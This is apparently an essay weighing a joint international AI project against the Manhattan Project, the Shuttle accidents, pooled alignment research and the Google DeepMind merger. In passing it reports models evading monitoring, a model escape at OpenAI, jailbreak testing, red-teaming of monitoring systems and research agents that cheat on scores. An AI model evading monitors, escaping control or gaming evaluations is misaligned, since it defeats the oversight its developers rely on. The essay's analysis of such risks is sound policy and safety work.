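The war with Japan was the most obvious reason to continue. Many officials expected an invasion to kill far more people than the bombs would. Japan was not a serious competitor in atomic research, but Groves's managers still felt pressure to race because they wanted to finish before the fighting ended by other means. Each Allied victory left them less time.

As the German threat faded, some leaders already saw the Soviet Union as a new rival, which gave them another reason to continue. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944, nine months before Rotblat left the project, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Ord lists among the motives for using it a wish to end the war before the Soviets could claim a share in Japan, and to strengthen the American position in Europe. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed telling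 the Soviets about the bomb before using it, to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill refused.

The money already spent also mattered. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, told Szilard that the country had spent two billion dollars and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping the bomb and compares it to the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing something only because one has already paid for it. Franck and colleagues answered that the public would understand keeping a weapon for an extreme emergency, and that the plants could be useful in peacetime.

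But momentum can be reasonable, because finishing a project may cost much less than starting it. A gas-filtering plant that purified uranium took 27 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and 89 percent of that went to construction. Suppose a government has spent $500 million building such a plant and needs another $60 million to run it long enough to make a bomb. Ministers who would never have approved $560 million at the start might sensibly approve the last $60 million. A joint AI project would be in the same position once it had bought its chips, because each further training run would look cheap compared with what its members had already spent.

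Secrecy kept doubts from spreading. Early in the project, Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organizer, told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Intelligence officers at Los Alamos insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. A censor inked out a sentence of the Franck Report just after the passage about fear of Germany. Few members of Congress knew about the project. So it was hard for scientists to find out how many colleagues shared their doubts, and almost nobody outside the project could ask whether the reason for hurrying still applied.

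Finally, nobody had the job of deciding whether to stop, so the project continued by default. Groves's task was to build the bomb, and even Rotblat did not expect him to end the project when Germany was defeated. The advisers considered how to use the bomb. The president could have stopped the work, but nothing required him to consider doing so, and Truman had taken office only in April 1945. After Japan surrendered, the United States went on producing material for more bombs.

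### Is this a fair comparison?

The project's leaders wanted a weapon and were still at war with Japan when the bomb was ready, so they saw no reason to pause. Pausing would not have made the bomb safer, whereas an AI developer would pause so that researchers could make a system safer. The project also had no rule about when to stop, so its history is not evidence that MAGIC would ignore its own rule, which would require it to stop scaling until someone proved its systems safe.

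This is a reasonable defense of a project whose members design it for caution from the beginning. It is a weaker defense of a national project meant to beat China, which would start with the Manhattan Project's motive. A rule would also need someone to apply it. Groves's standard of proof about Germany shows how easily a manager can accept a reason for haste on weak evidence and then ask for near certainty before giving it up.

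A pause could also have had drawbacks. *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, but several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. The essay predicts the same effect from pauses in AI. But the Soviet program was partly copying the American one through spies, so an American pause would probably have slowed the Soviets too. A leader loses less by pausing when its rivals rely more on its discoveries.

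### When a joint AI project would be likelier to pause

The Manhattan Project's history suggests several conditions that would make a pause more likely.

- Members write down why they are in a hurry, and agree on dates when they must check whether the reason still holds. In 1944 officials learned that Germany was falling behind, but the news didn't oblige them to decide anything.
- Work stops unless members vote to continue. Imagine nine members with one vote each. If six must vote to halt, five worried members can't stop the work, but if six must vote to continue, the same five can.
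- The people who can stop the work are not responsible for finishing it. A separate team also checks the safety case, as Ord proposes for the ignition question, and some of its members have the task of arguing against going ahead.
- Partners have a say in building the system as well as in using it. Britain had a formal veto only over use, and by the time there is something to use, the partners have already spent the money.
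- Staff can discuss their doubts with one another and take them to the members' governments without losing their jobs. This would be difficult in MAGIC, whose scientists would work in separate groups for security.
- Members plan for idle time in the budget, and have other uses for the equipment. This should be easier for AI than for the bomb, because chips that are not training a new model can run existing ones or test their safety.

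Members could write all of these rules into a treaty, but a government that still feared losing to China could find a new reason to hurry whenever the previous one no longer applied.

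## The Space Shuttle: schedule pressure without a domestic rival

Unlike the Manhattan Project, NASA had no wartime deadline when it lost two Space Shuttles, and no other American organization could launch people into space. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986 and Columbia on its way home in February 2003, killing seven people each time. Both times, investigators found schedule pressure as well as faulty hardware.

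### Why NASA promised so many flights

The Shuttle was a reusable spaceplane that NASA built to carry almost everything the United States sent into space. It took more than a quarter of the agency's budget, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors. GAO says NASA originally planned up to 60 flights a year. In 1985 it flew nine and was projecting 24 a year by 1990.

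NASA had promoted the Shuttle as a cheap, routine way to reach space, and it could be cheap only if it flew often. If, for example, staff and buildings cost $2.4 billion a year however many missions flew, each flight's share would be $100 million at 24 flights a year but $267 million at nine.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA had never provided the resources its flight schedule required. NASA's two flight simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, and the agency had scheduled 15 for 1986. Budget cuts removed $83 million from the $285 million that managers needed for spare parts, so technicians took parts from one Shuttle to use in another. Some launch workers worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before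 a planned liftoff.

Some deadlines came from the positions of the planets, not from competition or money. NASA planned to launch two probes toward Jupiter in May 1986, and if it missed that date it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. The probes needed a new booster with dangerous fuel, and managers put off safety improvements to the booster until after both launches.

The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for Challenger's launch. The pressure came from the program's own commitments, and having so few domestic rivals made it worse. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reproduces the commission's conclusion that relying on the Shuttle as the main launcher had created "a relentless pressure" to fly more. Owners of satellites with no other way into orbit had good reason to push for an early place on the Shuttle.

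### A seal that kept burning

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the Shuttle off the ground. Each was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected it to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center that managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA and Thiokol tried larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic joint.

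The second Shuttle flight, in 1981, came back with a partly burned O-ring. According to the commission, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable as more flights returned with it, and managers never called for grounding the Shuttle while engineers solved the problem. From December 1982, NASA classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after another ring failed, Marshall placed a formal hold on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, waived the hold for six flights in a row.

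Cold made the seals more dangerous because cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. The worst leak of soot past the first ring had occurred on a January 1985 launch, with the rings at 53°F (12°C) by Thiokol's calculation. For Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986, forecasters predicted an air temperature of about 26°F (−3°C).

### The call the night before

On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight.

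Thiokol's evidence was incomplete. A flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify the danger when asked. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He also said that a 53-degree limit might keep NASA from launching until April. He later said people had quoted this remark out of context and that he doubted the engineers in Utah had heard it. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

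Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching.

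Contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready, but that night, Lund told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could, because damaged seals had held before. Inconclusive data would usually have meant waiting for warmer weather, but with the burden of proof reversed, it meant launching.

The commission noted with surprise that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call. The managers on the call did not tell the senior officials in charge of the launch that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff because gas had escaped through a joint in the right booster.

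The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "in order to accommodate a major customer". This pressure didn't depend on a rival space agency either, because NASA was the only buyer of Shuttle boosters and a supplier that upset it could not sell them to anyone else. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports claims that Thiokol's managers were worried about a bid for the next booster contract. A joint AI project that was the only buyer of frontier training chips or safety tests would have similar power over its suppliers.

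### Schedule pressure or habit?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying Challenger as a case of misconduct. The commission's report had given the impression that managers had knowingly broken NASA's rules to keep to the schedule. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalled checking three of the most controversial alleged violations against NASA's procedures and finding that all three had followed the rules. Waiving a launch hold, for example, was a formal process that left a written record. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

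Vaughan calls the process behind it the normalization of deviance. A seal that should not burn at all comes back slightly burned. Engineers study it, make a repair and decide that this much damage is safe. The next flight comes back with a little more damage, which seems only slightly worse than what they have already accepted. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she explains that engineers could examine the seals only after a flight. The Shuttle kept returning, so their repairs seemed to work.

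The two explanations suggest different remedies. If managers knowingly took a risk to stay on schedule, a looser schedule or more honest managers might have saved Challenger. If they believed the joint was safe, an extra month might have changed nothing unless someone re-examined why they believed it.

Vaughan still thinks the schedule mattered. Aerossurance lists what she calls the culture of production as one of her three causes, along with normalization and the loss of information as reports moved up the hierarchy. In this culture, both managers and engineers had come to see trading some safety for cost and schedule as an ordinary part of the job. In her account, the schedule mattered mostly because it shaped what people considered normal over several years, and much less on the night of the call.

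The record fits parts of both accounts. NASA and Thiokol accepted the joint before the Shuttle first flew, so pressure to fly more often can't explain the whole history. But the commission's evidence about overtime, training and spare parts holds even if no one broke a rule. Frequent flights also left less time to notice problems. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit, so the review could not consider the O-ring damage that inspectors later found on that mission's boosters.

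### Columbia and the space station's deadline

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. Engineers asked for satellite pictures of the damage. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts that managers refused because they had decided, without adequate data, that the damage could be repaired after landing. Foam had struck the Shuttle on every mission. Sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the wing during reentry and the Shuttle broke up.

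The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA was working toward a fixed date. The International Space Station had gone billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress wanted proof that NASA could keep its promises. The agency's leaders had committed to a launch date of 19 February 2004 for the module that would complete the station's American core. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date, much like the clocks in Boeing's conference rooms. After foam hit one of the boosters in October 2002, managers let the next two missions, the second of which was Columbia's, launch before the study of the problem was due.

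If managers had declared the foam a danger to flight, they would have had to delay missions to the station, even though Columbia's last mission was not going there. The board concluded that managers worried more about schedule delays than about the damage to the wing.

The board also adopted Vaughan's idea that NASA had gradually come to accept foam strikes as normal. Its agreement is weaker support for her theory than it looks, because she worked for the board and wrote a chapter of its report.

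### Two pauses of more than two years

After each Shuttle accident, NASA stopped flying for far longer than any AI company has paused. The Shuttle was grounded for 32 months after Challenger, until September 1988, and for almost 30 months after Columbia. OpenAI's pause in 2026 lasted 11 days.

Being the only operator made it easier for NASA to ground the shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger accident. Congress kept paying NASA's staff and bought a replacement orbiter, and no American competitor could fly astronauts in NASA's place. A private company that depended on launch revenue would have had none during that time.

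NASA did have foreign competitors. The Soviet Union kept sending crews to its Mir space station while the Shuttle was grounded, and American leaders tolerated this, presumably because a Soviet lead in orbit did not threaten anyone's survival. The European company Arianespace had been competing with the Shuttle for satellite customers, using its Ariane rockets. President Reagan took the Shuttle out of the satellite business in August 1986, and Ariane became the leading commercial launcher. Arianespace could not benefit immediately, however, because an Ariane had failed in May 1986 and the company then stopped launching for more than 15 months.

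Arianespace's pause is weak evidence that a company with rivals can also stop for a long time, because its customers had few alternatives that year. The Shuttle was grounded, and two American rockets, Titan and Delta, also suffered failures. The 737 MAX is better evidence, since regulators kept it grounded for 20 months while Airbus went on selling jets, although Boeing did not choose that pause.

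After the Columbia accident, Russian Soyuz spacecraft helped NASA wait before flying the shuttle again. They carried people to the space station, whose crew shrank from three to two. Without Soyuz, NASA would have had to choose between returning the shuttle to flight early and leaving the station empty.

The pauses delayed a lot of work. The Jupiter probe Galileo launched in 1989 instead of 1986, and the Hubble Space Telescope didn't launch until 1990. NASA also cut its target to 16 flights a year and later to 10, and the National Academies estimated that the three remaining Shuttles could sustain only 8 to 10. The pauses didn't always fix the problem, either. The first flight after the loss of Columbia also shed a large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights for almost another year.

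NASA began both pauses only after people had died. It also had no domestic rival in July 1985, when it could have paused to redesign the joint, but it kept flying. Its monopoly made a long pause feasible, but did not give managers a reason to begin one.

### What hurries a project with no competitor

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team without rivals loses nothing by waiting, but NASA lost money, customers, launch dates and credibility with Congress when it waited. A joint AI project could also lose by waiting if its members expected medicines by a certain year, or if investors like those in MacAskill's plan wanted a return.

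The two accidents are evidence against the claim that removing competitors eliminates haste, but a merger could still reduce it. NASA's history doesn't show that a domestic competitor would have made the agency more careful. A second American Shuttle operator might have cut launch prices and flown in even colder weather.

AI planners could easily overlook the demand that a sole supplier faces, as the Shuttle did. If only one laboratory may build frontier AI, every member government with an urgent use for it will press the same managers. After Challenger, the United States moved satellites that did not need astronauts onto uncrewed rockets, which took some of that pressure off the Shuttle. MAGIC and MacAskill's project would both let companies keep building models below a limit, so hospitals and businesses would have something to use while the project waited.

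A joint project would also have to guard against normalization, which can happen without a rival or deadline. Suppose its rule is to stop if a model tries to evade monitoring in more than one of every 10,000 tasks. A new model does so twice in 10,000 tasks, researchers find both attempts harmless, and the members raise the limit to three. The next model does so three times and nothing goes wrong. Each decision looks reasonable compared with the last, and after several years the members could be running a model they would have shut down at the start.

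## Pooled alignment research: what concentration adds

Even a joint project as hurried as NASA could be worth having if it sped up alignment research. But competing companies can publish and cooperate without merging, so a merger's benefit is only the speedup beyond what they could achieve that way.

### How many people work on alignment

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, a field that includes alignment. They work at 67 organizations, an average of nine at each. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy. The post's estimate for technical safety in 2022 was 300.

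These figures are rough. The author guessed each organization's headcount from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. A reader found one organization listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Another pointed out that each update had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the real number could be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count, or between 900 and 1,200. The author also admits missing people who work on safety part-time. The documentary *The AI Doc* counts fewer than 200 people focused on AI safety, against more than 20,000 working on AGI, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Much of the difference probably comes from who counts as a safety researcher.

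Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for computing power. Companies rarely disclose how many of their chips run safety experiments, and their promises are a poor guide. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on superintelligence alignment. Fortune reported a year later that the team never received it.

Researchers are also spreading out. Singh reports that only slightly more than half of the 29 laboratories founded over two years had published any code. One of the 29 is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in 2024 with a safe superintelligence as its only goal. It has reportedly raised $8 billion. A merger of the five largest developers would leave out Safe Superintelligence and most of the 67 organizations in the LessWrong count.

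### What rivals already share

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Each company relaxed some of its own filters so that they would not interfere with the tests. They exchanged results before publishing them in August.

Anthropic used a version of Claude as an automated auditor that held long conversations with each model in invented situations, such as running a city's water supply during a drought. Claude also scored the results. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do harm, such as by giving them bomb recipes. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to agree with users too readily.

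OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did less well than o3 against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. For one test, OpenAI reused prompts that people had written to attack its own models, so Claude's good result is less impressive than it looks.

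Both companies mostly gained new ways of testing. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic had generally found problems OpenAI was already working on, though some of the scenarios were unusual. Anthropic improved its own tools. Bowman and colleagues give two reasons for such exchanges: companies publish much of their alignment research late or not at all, and no single team can try every useful kind of test.

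But neither company saw the other's unreleased models or training data, and Anthropic could not run tests that required reading a model's private reasoning. The exercise could show that GPT-4.1 was more willing than o3 to help with harmful requests, but not which part of its training was responsible.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, runs a more regular exchange. Since March 2025, members that signed an agreement have been able to share information about ways around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members have shared all three kinds of information and used it to improve safety, but it does not report how often. The Forum also has to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust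 law.

Members have since agreed on a common scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Without a scale, two companies could find the same jailbreak and disagree about its urgency. The Forum spends little on research. It had allocated more than $10 million through a partner fund, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), whereas METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. The Forum's members share warnings but not designs, like the airlines that pool flight data.

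### Evaluators who see more than a rival could

Embedded evaluators get much closer to the work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to speak to the six as they would to colleagues. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information from its reports, but these include details of model architecture, which other companies' researchers would want to see.

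OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to find out whether models try to work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

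These arrangements give evaluators narrower access than employees have. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal chat system and that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorized, and that OpenAI can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. Apollo says OpenAI has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavorable.

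An evaluator that works with several companies learns things the companies do not tell each other. METR spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with Redwood Research. It found new weaknesses at both. If one company had already fixed a flaw that the other still had, METR might be the only organization to know, but it would have to keep each company's secrets.

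Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* cites unnamed people who say the companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar someone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Employees may also become more cautious about talking to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them told CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

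A merger would end the commercial reason for this secrecy among its members, but not the security reason. Two MAGIC scientists in separate groups might know less about each other's experiments than two academics at different universities do.

### Five times the people, less than five times the progress

We can estimate what pooling adds by supposing that research output is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output, but if λ is 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many researchers. The economist Charles Jones used a λ like this in a 1995 model of economic growth to allow for researchers who duplicate each other's work.

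Suppose five companies each have 100 alignment researchers, and λ is 0.5. If they keep their work secret, each company has the square root of 100, or 10 units of research, to use. If they merge, the 500 researchers produce the square root of 500, or about 22.4 units, and all of them can use it, so each researcher has more than twice as much to work with.

If the five companies stayed separate but published everything immediately, each could read what the other four had found, so all five would have the output of 500 researchers, again about 22.4 units. A merger would then add little except coordination. For example, a manager might stop two groups from running the same experiment. If better coordination raised λ from 0.5 to 0.55, output would rise from 22.4 units to about 30.5, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than the gain from ending secrecy.

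| λ | One secret team of 100 | Pooled team of 500 | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 10 | 22.4 | 2.2 times |
| 0.75 | 31.6 | 105.7 | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 100 | 500 | 5 times |

The reason for the diminishing returns also matters. If the cause is duplication, the formula is the same whether or not the researchers share an employer, as long as they share their results. But if large organizations work slowly because people spend their time in meetings and waiting for approval, then λ applies to each team separately. In that case, five teams that published everything could have up to 50 units in total if their work did not overlap, and merging them would reduce this to 22.4.

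Real companies fall between full secrecy and full publication. They publish many results late, which does less harm than never publishing them. If every company published a year late, each would be working with what the others knew a year ago. A merger would remove that lag, but afterwards research would not go much faster than before, except by avoiding duplicated work.

### What evidence there is on λ

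Nobody has measured λ for alignment research, so the evidence comes from other sciences. *Research groups: How big should they be?* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) studied 398 heads of life-science groups in Britain. Larger groups published more, but a group twice the size published less than twice as much. This suggests a λ below 1 within groups, though it doesn't show how a whole field would respond to a merger.

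*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) compared more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. The study counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing its sources. Small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas.

If alignment needs a new idea, this finding is a reason to keep small groups. If it needs careful work on known methods, large teams may suit it better. However, Wu and colleagues compared teams that wrote a single paper, and most such teams have only a few members. A project with 500 researchers could still divide them into teams of four. People also choose team size to suit the problem, so differences between the problems may explain part of the result.

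There is a good case for keeping several approaches to alignment, because nobody knows which will work on much stronger systems. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written set of principles, while OpenAI teaches its models to reason about its safety rules before they answer. Anthropic describes a study, led by participants in its fellowship program with researchers from the Thinking Machines Lab, that put more than 300,000 dilemmas to models from four companies. The models often responded very differently. Such differences let researchers compare methods, and they make it less likely that one mistake will affect every system. A joint project could support competing teams, but they would share a director, a budget and probably a model. A director who misjudged a promising idea could end work on it everywhere. But if one method is clearly better, having several means some companies go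 on using a worse one.

### What papers leave out

Anyone can read a company's papers, and anyone with an account can test its released models. A merger would therefore add most by pooling what companies share least, which is unreleased models, training details and computing power.

Some of the most worrying failures of 2026 happened before the models were released. After the September escape at OpenAI, alignment researchers at other companies could read about it but could not examine the model. In a merged project, people who had spent years on similar failures at Anthropic or Google could have studied the model the same week.

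Training details would help researchers find the cause of a fault as well as its symptoms. If two companies' models had the same fault, the companies could compare their training data and the order of their training stages to see what the models had in common. A merged project would have both sets of records at first, but after a few years it might have only one family of models, and the comparison would no longer be possible.

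A university can read how a company tested a new safeguard on its largest model and still lack the chips to repeat the test. A merged project could move chips to whichever group had the best idea, though its leaders would decide how many went to safety.

Companies could share some of this without merging. METR's arrangement at Anthropic shows that a company can let outsiders use its internal tools. Several companies could give the same access to one team of alignment researchers, who would work on whichever models showed the most serious faults. The main obstacle is that the researchers would learn enough to help a rival. Merging would avoid this problem, but companies that stayed separate would need a contract to limit it.

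### Automated researchers and the shortage of chips

The number of human researchers may soon matter less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten alignment faults that already had public tests, including deception, excessive agreement with users and leaks of private information, and gave them to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8.

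Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training the fault out of a small model, and wrote a short paper explaining the method. If a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to be scored. It then posted the result on a forum the other agents could read, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

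In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, including on tests they had not seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20 percent on average.

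The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4 percent of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a better score. In Chen and colleagues' other experiment, which is closer to what a developer would do, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

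Chen and colleagues also ran a small, direct test of pooling by removing the shared forum. Without it, agents working on excessive agreement closed 17.1 percent of the gap instead of 23.3 percent. But the researchers ran each version only once. In a separate comparison, the complete system closed 29.4 percent, so its own results differed by about as much as the forum's apparent benefit. The gain also came from sharing results, which separate companies could do too.

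Copies of the same AI may have a lower λ than people do, because they tend to think of the same things. On the problem of excessive agreement, 98 percent of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique. Giving five agents different starting ideas, supplied by human researchers, did not help, at least on problems this easy to score.

The price of these agents could change the value of a merger. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. When an experiment needs one chip for half an hour, people are by far the largest cost, so using agents makes the research much cheaper. But harder faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers might need many long runs to see them.

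Suppose one such experiment uses 100 chips for a week and each chip rents for $3 an hour. The chips cost $50,400. A person who spends 40 hours on the experiment adds $6,000, and an agent that works all week adds less than $700. Replacing the person with the agent cuts the total cost by only about 9 percent. A company with a thousand agents could propose far more experiments than one with a hundred people, but it could run only as many as its chips allowed.

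If this is how alignment research develops, merging the companies' staff would add little, because each company could have as many AI researchers as its chips could run. Merging their chips would add more. Five separate companies could avoid repeating each other's experiments by publishing their results, but they could not easily combine their chips for one very large experiment. Even after a merger, agents working on capabilities would compete for the same chips.

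Human researchers would still be scarce for problems that nobody has a good way to test. Chen and colleagues' agents needed a score to improve, and there might be no reliable score for a model that had learned to hide its intentions. They also cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems, because people may not notice the agents' mistakes. Few people can judge that kind of work, and most of them don't have access to the strongest models at one another's companies. A merger could bring these people together and give them access to those models, which a rule requiring companies to publish would not do.

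## The Google Brain and DeepMind merger: does pooling speed up capabilities?

Pooling can also speed up capabilities, as Google hoped when it merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023. Google Brain, part of the company's research division, had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, was best known for AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading Go players.

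### One laboratory, to go faster

Speed was the main reason Google gave for the merger. In *Google DeepMind*, chief executive Sundar Pichai and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, told staff that one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis (2023), who became head of the merged unit, added in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that decision-making needed to be simpler. Both men also promised safe and responsible development.

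*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind its competitors. The Next Web reported that the two laboratories had become rivals. The merger may therefore have ended a rivalry within Google, but its purpose was to help Google compete with other companies.

Jeff Dean, a co-founder of Google Brain, became chief scientist and led work on a series of large models for text, images and other media, which became Gemini. Google Research stayed separate and at first kept some of the teams that built models. Google moved those teams into the merged laboratory a year later, and Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that this would put all the model building that needed the most computing power in one place.

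### Three years later

In the same 2024 message, Pichai credited the merger with helping to speed up Gemini. This is weak evidence because he had ordered the merger, but Google did catch up enough to compete with OpenAI. By August 2026 its Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, according to a message from Pichai reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

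That message also announced that Hassabis was handing over leadership of the laboratory and that Dean was leaving. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, while OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, thought the laboratory was falling apart. Three other senior engineers, including Quoc Le, another co-founder of Google Brain, left with Dean to found a company. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, one of Gemini's leaders had already gone to OpenAI in June.

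Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that replacing Hassabis with Koray Kavukcuoglu meant little, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory from day to day. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, by contrast, claimed that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, and blamed departures and poor decisions about who got computing power. That claim looks premature, since Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn.

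We can't easily credit the merger with Google's catching up or blame it for the delays. Google had good reason to put more people and chips into language models after ChatGPT appeared, and could have done so with two laboratories. The whole industry was also training much larger models each year. As for the delays, some staff resigned over a deal that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI, which had nothing to do with the merger. We can say only that merging didn't secure a lasting lead. Anthropic, which did not merge with anyone and probably had less computing power, was ahead of Google by the summer of 2026.

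### Safety work and publication

The 2023 merger left Google's responsible AI researchers outside the new laboratory. In 2024 Google moved them in to bring them closer to the people building the models, and put some other teams into a central Trust and Safety group. Supporters of a joint project expect this kind of closer contact, but it took a second reorganization, and Google could have moved the researchers without the merger. Nobody seems to have measured whether the researchers found more problems afterwards or had more power to delay a release.

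The merger also brought DeepMind closer to Google's commercial products. DeepMind's founders had reportedly spent years trying to get a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they didn't think one company should control powerful AI, but Google had refused.

The merger's effect on publication is even less clear. Pichai and Hassabis did not mention publishing when they announced it. Even if Google's researchers have published less since 2023, competition could explain the decline, because companies that did not merge also hold back much of their alignment research.

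### Ten months of growth at once

The argument that pooling speeds up capabilities applies beyond Google. The size of a training run is limited by how many chips one organization can gather and how long it can run them. A merger combines the members' chips, so it raises that limit.

If four developers with the same number of chips pooled them all, the merged project would have four times as much computing power as any one of them had. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a fourfold increase takes log 4 ÷ log 5 of a year, or about ten months. The merged project could therefore start a run about ten months before any of the developers could have started it alone.

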